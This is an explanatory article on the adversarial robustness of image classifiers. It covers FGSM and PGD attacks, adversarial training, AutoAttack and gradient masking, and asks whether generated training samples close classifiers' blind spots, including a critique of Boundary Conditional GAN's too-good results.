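# Can generated training samples cover a classifier's blind spots, and do they hold up against worst-case attacks?

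## What are a classifier's blind spots, and what is a worst-case attack?

Adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies inputs chosen deliberately to make a program fail. The program is usually a classifier, which gives each input a label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "harmful" or "harmless" for a message. Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples and then test it on new ones. On many image tasks it now labels almost all of them correctly, but the same classifier will often mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice.

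One proposed remedy is more training data. Real examples are expensive to collect and label, so researchers make artificial ones with a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce similar ones. They can add these samples to the training set, and can also use them as starting points for attacks that the classifier learns to withstand. Alternatively, they can use the generative model only after training, to clean each input just before the classifier labels it, which is called purification. A good result for one of these uses is not evidence that the others work.

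### Boundaries, manifolds and generators

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a convenient example because many experiments on the subject use it. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so a list of 3,072 numbers describes it completely, and it can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Each colour value has 256 possible levels, so the space holds roughly 10^7,398 different pictures, nearly all of which look like static. Realistic photographs occupy a very thin part of the space, called the data manifold.

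The space is like an ordinary room, and the manifold is like a large, slightly curled sheet of paper hanging in it. Every point in the room is a possible picture, but only the points on the paper are realistic ones. Frogs occupy the left half of the sheet and trucks the right half, and the training examples are dots on it. The classifier divides the whole room into a frog zone and a truck zone, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. Training forces that surface to cross the paper somewhere between the frog dots and the truck dots. It hardly constrains where the surface runs through the empty air, so the surface may well bend and run alongside the paper, very close to the frogs.

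In this analogy, a generative model puts new dots on the paper. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into pictures while another learns to tell those pictures from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. Decoding new codes produces new pictures. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and makes a new one by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. All three models only approximate the sheet, so some of the dots they generate miss it.

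### Two things called blind spots

The term "blind spots" goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who discovered that deep networks have adversarial examples. They took an image x that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for a small change r that would make the network answer l. In symbols, they minimised

c · ‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1,

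where the loss is low when the network answers l and the constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The search nearly always succeeded, and the changes were hard to see. In one comparison on handwritten digits, the network got none of the altered images right. It still got 51% right when the researchers added random noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits. Many of the altered images also misled other networks, including some that had learned from different training data, so the errors were not accidents of one training run.

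Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these errors lie in pockets in the space of images. The pockets would be so improbable that test images almost never fall in one, but so finely scattered that nearly every image has one close by, much as every real number has rational numbers close by.

The pocket picture has held up poorly, and Szegedy himself was among those who rejected it a year later. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an image of a digit along a single direction in input space and recorded the network's outputs. The network misclassified the image over long unbroken stretches of that line. They explained this with a linear classifier, which computes a score by multiplying each of n input values by a weight and adding the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score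 moves by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a shift of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score moves by about 92 times m. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all about equally large, they typically move the score by only 1.7 times m. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave linearly enough over short distances for this effect to matter.

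Well-placed samples might correct errors one at a time if they sat in isolated pockets, though there would be hopelessly many. But if errors form broad regions right beside the data, the problem is the position of the classifier's boundary along the whole data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, regard both the pocket account and the linear one as superseded by the view that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and their measurements support that view. They also found misclassified images on the manifold, which they argue are ordinary generalisation errors.

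A "blind spot" can be either a coverage gap or an off-manifold error. A coverage gap is a range of realistic inputs with few or no training examples, such as frogs photographed from below if the training set contains hardly any. The classifier gets these inputs wrong because it has had little to learn from. An off-manifold error occurs on an input just outside the set of realistic ones, even where there are many training examples nearby. The two are somewhat related in practice, since adversarial examples often occur where data are sparse, according to *It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023).

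Generated samples can in principle fill a coverage gap, provided the generator reaches the region and the labels are right. But a perfectly realistic sample cannot land on an off-manifold error, because such errors by definition lie outside the set of realistic inputs. Generated data could reduce these errors only indirectly, by changing how the classifier behaves in the off-manifold space around each training point.

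### What the attacker may do

An attacker without limits could replace the frog with a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, small enough that the true label should stay the same. The most common budget uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single color value. For example, if a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 64 on a scale from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 56 to 72. The attacker may change every other pixel by up to the same amount, independently. On the scale from 0 to 1 that most papers use, 8/255 is about 0.031.

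The ℓ2 norm instead measures the straight-line distance between the two pictures, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move one colour value halfway across its range, or spread it evenly over all 3,072 values, moving each by only about 2.3 levels out of 255. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that neither norm is a good model of what real adversaries do, but argue that a classifier that fails under these simple limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

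An attack's strength depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's full design and weights, while a black-box attacker knows neither and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Robustness research mostly assumes white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its method secret.

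White-box access is valuable because it yields a gradient. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier with weights θ gets worse at giving image x its true label y. The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of slopes, one for each colour value, and it tells the attacker whether raising that value slightly would increase the loss or reduce it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses this list once:

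x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The attack moves every colour value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. On a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, a single step of ε = 0.007 changed a well-known network's answer. A step of that size is about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

FGSM assumes that the slopes stay the same across the whole step, and in a deep network they do not. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes after each:

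xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings any value more than ε from the original or outside the valid colour range back within those limits. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a typical current set-up of ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, and the other six allow for corrections. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the run from several such points.

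### Training against attacks

The same search can serve the defender. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ to each training image that raises the classifier's loss the most. The outer part is ordinary training of the weights θ, but on the changed images. In practice, one runs PGD on a batch of images, updates the weights on the results, and repeats this with the next batch, so that each attack is computed against the current version of the classifier.

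The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a large network, so the method depends on PGD coming close. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also found that robust classifiers need considerably larger networks. A robust classifier's boundary must avoid a small box around every data point, which requires a more intricate surface than just separating the points. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried.

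In an earlier control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier on FGSM examples and others on images with random noise of the same maximum size. A classifier with neither kind of training mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples cut this to 17.9%, while training on the two kinds of random noise left it at 86.2% and 90.4%. Both approaches add points near each image, but random points rarely fall where the classifier is wrong. FGSM is a weak attack, so the 17.9% error rate makes the trained classifier look more robust than it is, but the contrast with noise is still hard to dismiss.

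### Measuring the worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Because it is an average, it is easy to estimate by sampling, but rare failures are hard to find that way. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, while an adversary searching for one may find it quickly.

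Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 levels for each, so there can be about 10^3,780 altered versions, too many to check. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. An image may survive because no harmful change exists or because the attack missed it, so the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

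PGD is a less reliable test of robustness than early experiments suggested. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to its fixed step size and the loss it maximizes. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. The first two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses no gradients and submits up to 5,000 queries per image. Users have no parameters to tune, which removes one way of overstating a classifier's robustness. On more than 50 classifiers from published papers, a version of AutoAttack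 that uses slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all cases but one. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

The public leaderboard RobustBench applies AutoAttack to submitted classifiers under fixed budgets, including 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 robust models on it across four tracks. The top CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Out of 10,000 test images, it misclassifies about 640 without an attack and about 1,830 more under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on clean images, so robustness still lowers clean accuracy by nearly six points, even for the top entry.

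*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) excludes from its leaderboard classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers that make random choices while labelling, and classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input. Such features often make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust. Much of the work on purification, in which a generative model cleans inputs, depends on this randomness, so the leaderboard is mainly useful for judging the effect of generated training data and offers little help in judging purification.

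### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the classifier's errors. Croce and Hein show that simply rescaling a classifier's scores can cause it. A classifier converts raw scores into probabilities and picks the class with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but makes the probability of the chosen class almost exactly 1. The gradient of the standard loss shrinks as that probability approaches 1, until the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. In one published CIFAR-10 classifier, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD avoids this problem by maximising a loss that does not depend on the scale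 of the scores.

Masking may be deliberate or accidental, and a practitioner who sees the attack fail may conclude that the model is robust when a more sophisticated attacker could still break it, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and Carlini and colleagues describe symptoms that a reader can look for in a paper's own results:

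- Accuracy stays flat as the budget grows. Every change available at 4/255 is still available at 8/255, along with many more, so a working attack should succeed more often.
- A many-step attack is no stronger than a one-step attack. This usually means that the longer search has become stuck.
- A black-box attack beats the white-box attacks. Someone with full access can always ignore the extra information, so full access should never be a handicap.
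- Accuracy stays above chance at an unlimited budget. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture into the same solid grey, and no classifier can sort identical grey squares into ten classes.

RobustBench includes a clear case of a black-box attack finding errors that gradient-based attacks missed. One defence's paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%. More than ten points of that drop came from Square Attack, AutoAttack's black-box attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, robust accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

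These symptoms justify suspicion, but Carlini and colleagues warn that some completely ineffective defences would probably pass every check on their list. They ask instead for adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. The designer works out why existing attacks might fail against it, then changes the loss, the gradient estimate or the whole search method accordingly. Because such tailored attacks cannot be standardised, RobustBench also accepts results from outside researchers' adaptive attacks, and its maintainers treat the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found as the best available estimate for each model.

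## Why should generated samples close the gaps?

The case for training on generated samples has four premises:

1. The training data leave gaps. Some kinds of realistic input have few or no training examples.
2. The decision boundary is unreliable in those gaps, because no training examples hold it in place there.
3. A generative model can produce realistic examples inside the gaps, with the right labels.
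4. Training on these examples moves the boundary to where it should be.

All four premises concern coverage gaps. To help against worst-case attacks, the correction in premise 4 must also reach off-manifold errors.

The evidence below mostly concerns the first two premises. Two later sections, on aiming a generator at the decision boundary and on using more and better samples, cover whether a generator can supply useful examples in the gaps (premise 3). Two others, on where attacks land and on attacking each generated sample during training, test whether the examples correct the boundary (premise 4). The section on adaptive attacks covers whether the measured corrections are real. Purification doesn't need premise 4 because it leaves the classifier unchanged. The section on text classifiers tests the whole argument outside images.

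### The gap hypothesis

In *AutoGAN*, Lindqvist, Sugrim and Izmailov (2018) attribute adversarial examples to gaps in the manifold, which arise because the training data sample it unevenly. A classifier tends to put its boundary about halfway between the examples of neighbouring classes. If frog examples are missing from a patch near the trucks, the nearest frogs are further back, and the boundary shifts into the region that belongs to frogs. The classifier then labels frogs between the shifted boundary and the correct one as trucks. A correctly classified frog close to the shifted boundary needs only a tiny change to be labelled a truck.

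This would explain why the changes can be so small. It would also explain why an altered image often fools several classifiers at once, because the same gap shifts all their boundaries in the same way. On this view, adversarial training works because it fills the gaps with extra points.

The experiments in *AutoGAN* don't test the hypothesis directly. Lindqvist and colleagues illustrate a gap with a drawing but don't measure one. Their defence is also closer to purification than to extra training data, because one network redraws each input and a second network labels the result. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the defence labelled 89% of FGSM-altered images correctly, compared with 1% for a classifier trained without adversarial examples. FGSM is a weak attack, and the result would be much the same if the errors lay off the manifold.

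### Robustness falls with distance from the training data

Much better evidence for the first two premises comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. They wanted to know whether adversarially trained classifiers fail more often on test images that are unlike the training images. Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure likeness, because shifting a frog slightly to the left changes most of the pixels. They therefore compared features, the lists of numbers that a trained network computes in one of its later layers. For a test image x they defined

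D(x) = (1/k) · Σ ‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖,

where h computes the features, x₁ to x_k are the k training images nearest to x in feature space, and k was usually 5.

They grouped the test images by D and attacked the ones the classifier had labelled correctly. The attack succeeded more often as D increased, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the trend held when they raised k to 1,000. Using features from an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one also made little difference.

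This is a correlation, and distance may partly be a proxy for something else. An odd or ambiguous picture is likely to be both far from the training images and close to the true border between two classes, where a small change can easily flip any classifier's prediction. A comparison across datasets is even weaker evidence. Attack success rates were 6.4% on Fashion-MNIST, 9.7% on MNIST and 37.9% on CIFAR-10, and the divergence between test and training sets rises in the same order on one statistical measure. But that is only three datasets, each with a different perturbation budget, and ranking them by average distance to the training set reverses the order of Fashion-MNIST and MNIST.

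Zhang and colleagues then tried to create blind spots on purpose. They changed the contrast and brightness of each test image with

x′ = αx + β,

where pixel values run from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), α is slightly below 1 and β is zero or slightly above. The new image x′ is still an obvious digit, and the classifier still labels it correctly. They then attacked x′ as if it were an ordinary test image. Lowering the contrast also makes a fixed budget relatively larger, so they reported results for a budget shrunk by the factor α as well. The background column below converts their settings to a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

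| α | β | Background | Clean accuracy | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

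Clean accuracy hardly changes, but the classifier goes from resisting about nine in ten attacks to resisting almost none. The same thing happened to a classifier built with Wong and Kolter's method, which mathematically guarantees robustness on the training images. At a budget of 0.1, a change of α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 to its MNIST images raised the attack's success rate from 2.15% to 86.35%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack goes beyond the usual rules, because the brightness change and the attack together can exceed the budget. Still, a user would expect a robust digit reader to cope with slightly grey paper.

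However, the brightness change barely altered the distribution of D, so Zhang and colleagues could not reliably detect the shifted images by their distance from the training set. Robustness collapsed on these images even though, as measured by D, they were about as close to the training data as before. D is therefore not a reliable way to locate the gaps.

In my view a more specific explanation fits the table better.

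*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) points to evidence that adversarially trained MNIST networks learn threshold filters, which ignore any pixel darker than a certain level. If the attacker's budget is 0.3, a threshold at 0.3 removes any change to a black background. On a grey background, the attacker can raise pixels above the threshold. The brightest level the attacker can reach there is the background value plus the budget, and across all the results in the table, the attack's success rate never falls as this sum rises. It is 9.7% at 0.30, 52.3% at 0.34, 82.5% at 0.37 and 99.95% at 0.51. This is still a coverage gap, because MNIST has almost no digits on grey backgrounds, but varying the brightness of the training images would probably fill most of it without a generative model.

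Zhang and colleagues also estimate that about half of the CIFAR-10 test images already lie in blind spots. They seem to be counting vulnerable images rather than images far from the training data. Their CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 13% of test images without an attack, and the attack succeeds on 37.9% of the rest, so it gets 46% wrong in total. If that is where the estimate comes from, it restates the classifier's robust accuracy and isn't separate evidence that gaps cause the vulnerability.

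They doubt that more data can solve the problem. They argue that augmentation may remove some blind spots, but that nobody can enumerate all possible inputs in a high-dimensional space. That is true, but a classifier only needs to see enough inputs to generalise.

### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt and colleagues worked out how many training examples are enough in a simple case. Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. One class is centred on θ and the other on −θ, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every number. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, while σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), so for large d the noise in any single number can be much larger than the signal. The d numbers together still identify the class. One training example x with label y = ±1 is enough to give a classifier that has, with high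 probability, an error rate of at most 1%. This classifier uses y·x as its weights and predicts the class from the sign of the weighted sum.

Because the classifier is linear, small shifts add up, and an attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. After averaging n training examples, each weight still contains noise of about σ/√n. While that noise dominates, the attacker can remove roughly ε · d · σ/√n from the score, and the class signal contributes only about d. The classifier therefore resists the attack only if n is larger than about ε²σ². At the highest noise level, σ² grows like √d, so the number of examples needed grows like ε²√d. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55.

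Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning method has a robust error of nearly 50%, no better than guessing. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ has no entry larger than ε. The attacker can therefore subtract the whole estimate from one class and add it to the other, and the learner can no longer tell them apart.

With real images, too, a network can fit a boundary that is robust on its training examples but doesn't generalise to new ones. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images, although it labelled about 87% of unaltered test images correctly.

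The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every number is either +1 or −1, and rounding each input value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Xiong and colleagues describe a later result for linear classifiers, in which robustness needs no extra data if the classes are much further apart than the perturbation budget. The two-Gaussian theorem therefore makes it plausible that a shortage of data explains poor robustness on photographs, but doesn't prove it.

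Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the explanation by adding real images. They took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, of which CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset. They used an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to predict a label for each image, then ran adversarial training on the new images and the original 50,000 together. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method of the same type, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The robust accuracy figures come from PGD attacks, so true robust accuracy may be somewhat lower.

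The guessed labels did little harm. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, extra images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% with the true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled ones gave. This is encouraging for generated samples, many of which also need a classifier to label them.

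When Carmon and colleagues used the same 500,000 images in ordinary training, however, clean accuracy reached 96.4% but robust accuracy was zero. Premise 4 therefore fails for ordinary training even when the extra images are real photographs. The team also tried two strong forms of augmentation, which make altered copies of the training images, and found essentially no gain in robustness. So it matters a great deal whether generated images are more like new photographs or more like altered copies.

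### The chance of missing a region

Suppose that one kind of picture, such as a frog seen from below through wet glass, makes up a share p of all realistic inputs. The chance that n independent samples include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For p = 1 in a million and n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the chance of having no such picture is e^(−0.05), or about 95%. With 50 million independent samples, the chance is e^(−50), which is practically zero, and the expected number of such pictures is about 50.

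A test set of 10,000 images has only a 1% chance of containing an example from a region this rare. But there may be many such regions. If 100,000 of them together make up a tenth of all realistic inputs, the training set has no examples from about 95,000 of them, and nearly one in ten new inputs comes from those regions.

Even 50 million generated samples may not solve the problem, because the calculation assumes that the generator produces pictures from the region at their true rate. If it makes such pictures only once in a billion samples, then 50 million samples have a 95% chance of missing the region, the same as the original training set. The generator was trained on those same 50,000 images, which most likely contained no example. If they did contain one, it would make up 1 in 50,000 of the training set, twenty times its true share, and a generator that memorised it could produce about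 a thousand near-copies of a single picture.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi et al., 2021) gives formal conditions under which generated data can fully replace real data in adversarial training. If the classifier has unlimited capacity, the generator only needs to give every region of realistic inputs a probability above zero. The conditions for a classifier of limited size require the generator to match the true distribution. The weaker condition offers little assurance in practice, because a probability of one in a billion satisfies it.

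Their conditions also require the classifier that labels the samples to be right on every realistic input. This is hard to reconcile with premise 2, because a labeller trained on the same images has an unreliable boundary in the same gaps. It is therefore most likely to mislabel the samples that matter most. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarial training still benefited when the labeller was only about 74% accurate, but this result concerns average robustness and doesn't show that the labels in the gaps were good enough.

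### What a generator can add

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every method that starts from n examples, including training a generator on those examples and then training a classifier on millions of its samples. So in the two-Gaussian model, generated samples can't get around the shortage of data. With real images, they can help in two ways. The generator's design may include useful assumptions about images, or the samples may help a classifier use information in the training set that it would otherwise miss.

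Particle physicists would like to replace some of their computationally intensive simulations with generated data, so they have tried to measure the value of a generator's assumptions. *GANplifying Event Samples* (Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2020) found in simple examples that generated samples can describe a distribution more precisely than the training set alone. In *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022), a GAN was trained on 100 data points. Its first 100 generated points were worth as much as 100 real ones, the next 900 were worth only another 100, and the total levelled off at just under 300 real points however many more it generated. The gain came from the network's tendency to learn smooth distributions, which lets it fill in the spaces between data points.

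Some errors remain no matter how many samples are generated. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) considers a generator that learns the mean of a distribution from 100 points. The mean of those points will typically be off by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the generator inherits that error. Generating a million samples gives a very precise estimate of the wrong mean. The two findings are compatible because smoothness helps to fill in the spaces between data points but can't be used to detect that the whole sample lies too far to one side. By the same reasoning, a generator trained on pictures of frogs from the side and from above might well produce convincing frogs from an angle in between, but it has much less information about a kind of picture that resembles nothing in its training set.

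*Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2019) studies how much a dataset can be enlarged before a judge who knows the true distribution, but hasn't seen the original data, can reliably tell it from a genuine set. For d-dimensional Gaussian data with an unknown mean, n samples can become about n + n/√d. With CIFAR-10's size and dimension, that is roughly 900 extra samples, up to a constant factor, which is far fewer than 50 million. Photographs aren't Gaussian, and samples can be useful for training without fooling a perfect judge, so this result doesn't limit how much generated images can help a classifier. The paper also notes that amplification adds no new information but may make the existing information easier for some algorithms to use. This may be much of the reason generated samples raise robust accuracy in adversarial training.

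For real images, Gowal and colleagues tested whether generators merely copy their training data. They drew 10,000 samples from each of several generators trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, and found each sample's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other samples. For a diffusion model, 29.3% of the samples were closest to a training image and 29.2% to a test image. If the model were copying, far more samples would be closest to training images, as happened with Mixup, a form of augmentation that blends pairs of training images (90% against 4%). In this respect the diffusion model's output is more like new photographs than altered copies, which is good evidence for premise 3 in the well-populated parts of the manifold. The comparison can't settle the matter for rare regions, because the test set mostly misses them too. It also relies on distances in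 feature space, as D does, and D did not detect the grey backgrounds on MNIST.

A theorem by Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, has a similar limitation. They measure a classifier's robustness as the average distance from an input to the nearest one that it mislabels. They prove that this average differs between generated and real data by at most the distance between the two distributions, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the generated samples of each class to turn them into real ones. Average robustness therefore carries over to real data if the generator is good. But if the generator leaves out a region with a probability of one in a million, the bound grows by only about a millionth of the distance to that region. The guarantee barely weakens even if the classifier is wrong throughout the region, yet an attacker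 who can choose the starting picture needs only one such region.

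## Does it help to aim the generator at the decision boundary?

A generator that samples at random mostly produces typical pictures, which the classifier already labels correctly. Training on another thousand ordinary frog pictures will barely move the boundary between frogs and trucks. Several research teams have therefore tried to generate or select samples close to the boundary, hoping that a few of these can improve the classifier as much as a very large random set.

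### Boundary Conditional GAN

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, tried the most literal version of the idea. They started with a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a class name along with its random numbers and tries to draw a picture of that class. They then changed what the generator minimises to

L_G + β · KL(U ‖ P(y | x)).

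L_G is the usual loss, which is low when the picture x looks real and shows the requested class. P(y | x) is the set of class probabilities that the defended classifier assigns to x, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets the weight of this term. With two classes, a 50/50 prediction adds nothing to the loss, a 90/10 prediction adds 0.51β and a 99/1 prediction adds 1.61β. The generator can therefore lower its loss by moving a picture that the classifier confidently labels a frog towards the decision boundary, while L_G discourages it from producing noise.

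The whole defence has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Train the GAN with the extra term, keeping the classifier's weights fixed.
3. Retrain the classifier on the generated samples, each labelled with the class requested from the generator. Mix in real images to protect clean accuracy.
4. Attack the retrained classifier to measure its robustness.

Step 3 is ordinary training, so the classifier never learns from attacked images. Sun and colleagues see this as an advantage. They argue that an attack such as PGD finds adversarial examples in only some of the directions around an image, so training on its output gives limited protection against other attacks. They expect samples near the boundary to protect against future attacks as well, because these samples "can represent almost all directions of adversarial examples".

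They illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing, where a few points can cover the nearby stretch of boundary. But a CIFAR-10 image can vary in 3,072 independent directions, and L_G excludes most of them by keeping the samples close to realistic images.

The extra term is also a poor guide to the boundary when there are more than two classes. With ten classes, it is zero only if the classifier gives each of them 10%. A picture exactly on the frog–truck boundary, with 49% for each and the other 2% spread evenly over the remaining eight classes, has a divergence of 2.63. That is only a little lower than the 3.20 of a picture that the classifier calls a frog with 98% confidence. The term mostly rewards pictures that the classifier can't place in any class. Sun and colleagues demonstrated the method on two classes of points in a plane, where this problem doesn't arise.

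They took the term from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), who did want images that belonged to no class. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* describes how they taught a classifier to give uniform predictions on inputs unlike its training data, so that a detector could flag those inputs. Aiming helped in their two-dimensional example. The classifier learned to do this better from 100 outside points drawn from a small box around the data than from 100 drawn from a box about six times as large.

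But a GAN trained this way may cover only part of its target. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, a 2019 paper on the same detection problem, found that such a GAN generated samples near the data but did not follow its whole edge, even after much tuning. This makes the claim of "almost all directions" harder to believe, although the edge of the data is different from a decision boundary between classes.

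### Results that look too good

Sun and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | FGSM, budget 0.01 | FGSM, budget 0.03 | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 44.9 | 23.0 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 76.2 | 68.3 | 54.3 | 38.9 | 34.4 |
| Defensive distillation | 84.9 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 0.0 |
| Boundary Conditional GAN | 80.9 | 80.3 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.7 |

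No attack lowers Boundary Conditional GAN's accuracy by as much as one percentage point. On MNIST, it has 97.7% clean accuracy and keeps 97.3% under FGSM at a budget of 0.4, or 40% of the range from black to white.

These results would be very surprising for ordinary training. Carmon and colleagues got zero robust accuracy from it, even after adding 500,000 real photographs. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that a much larger network later reached only about 65% at a budget of 8/255, even with adversarial training and 100 million generated images.

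The table shows two warning signs of gradient masking. Tripling the FGSM budget lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points, and eight-step PGD is no more effective than single-step FGSM. The defence in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) passes both checks. Its accuracy under PGD falls from 44.8% to 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1% with each doubling of the budget from 8/255 to 64/255. At 8/255, its accuracy is 76.8% after one step of PGD and 44.8% after forty.

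The Carlini–Wagner column is even stranger. This attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The version that Sun and colleagues describe penalises larger changes but doesn't limit their size, so a thorough search should succeed on every image. An accuracy of 80.7% means the search failed on almost every image the classifier labels correctly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses a similar check, running PGD with no limit on the size of the change, and found that the accuracy of one published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, did not fall to zero.

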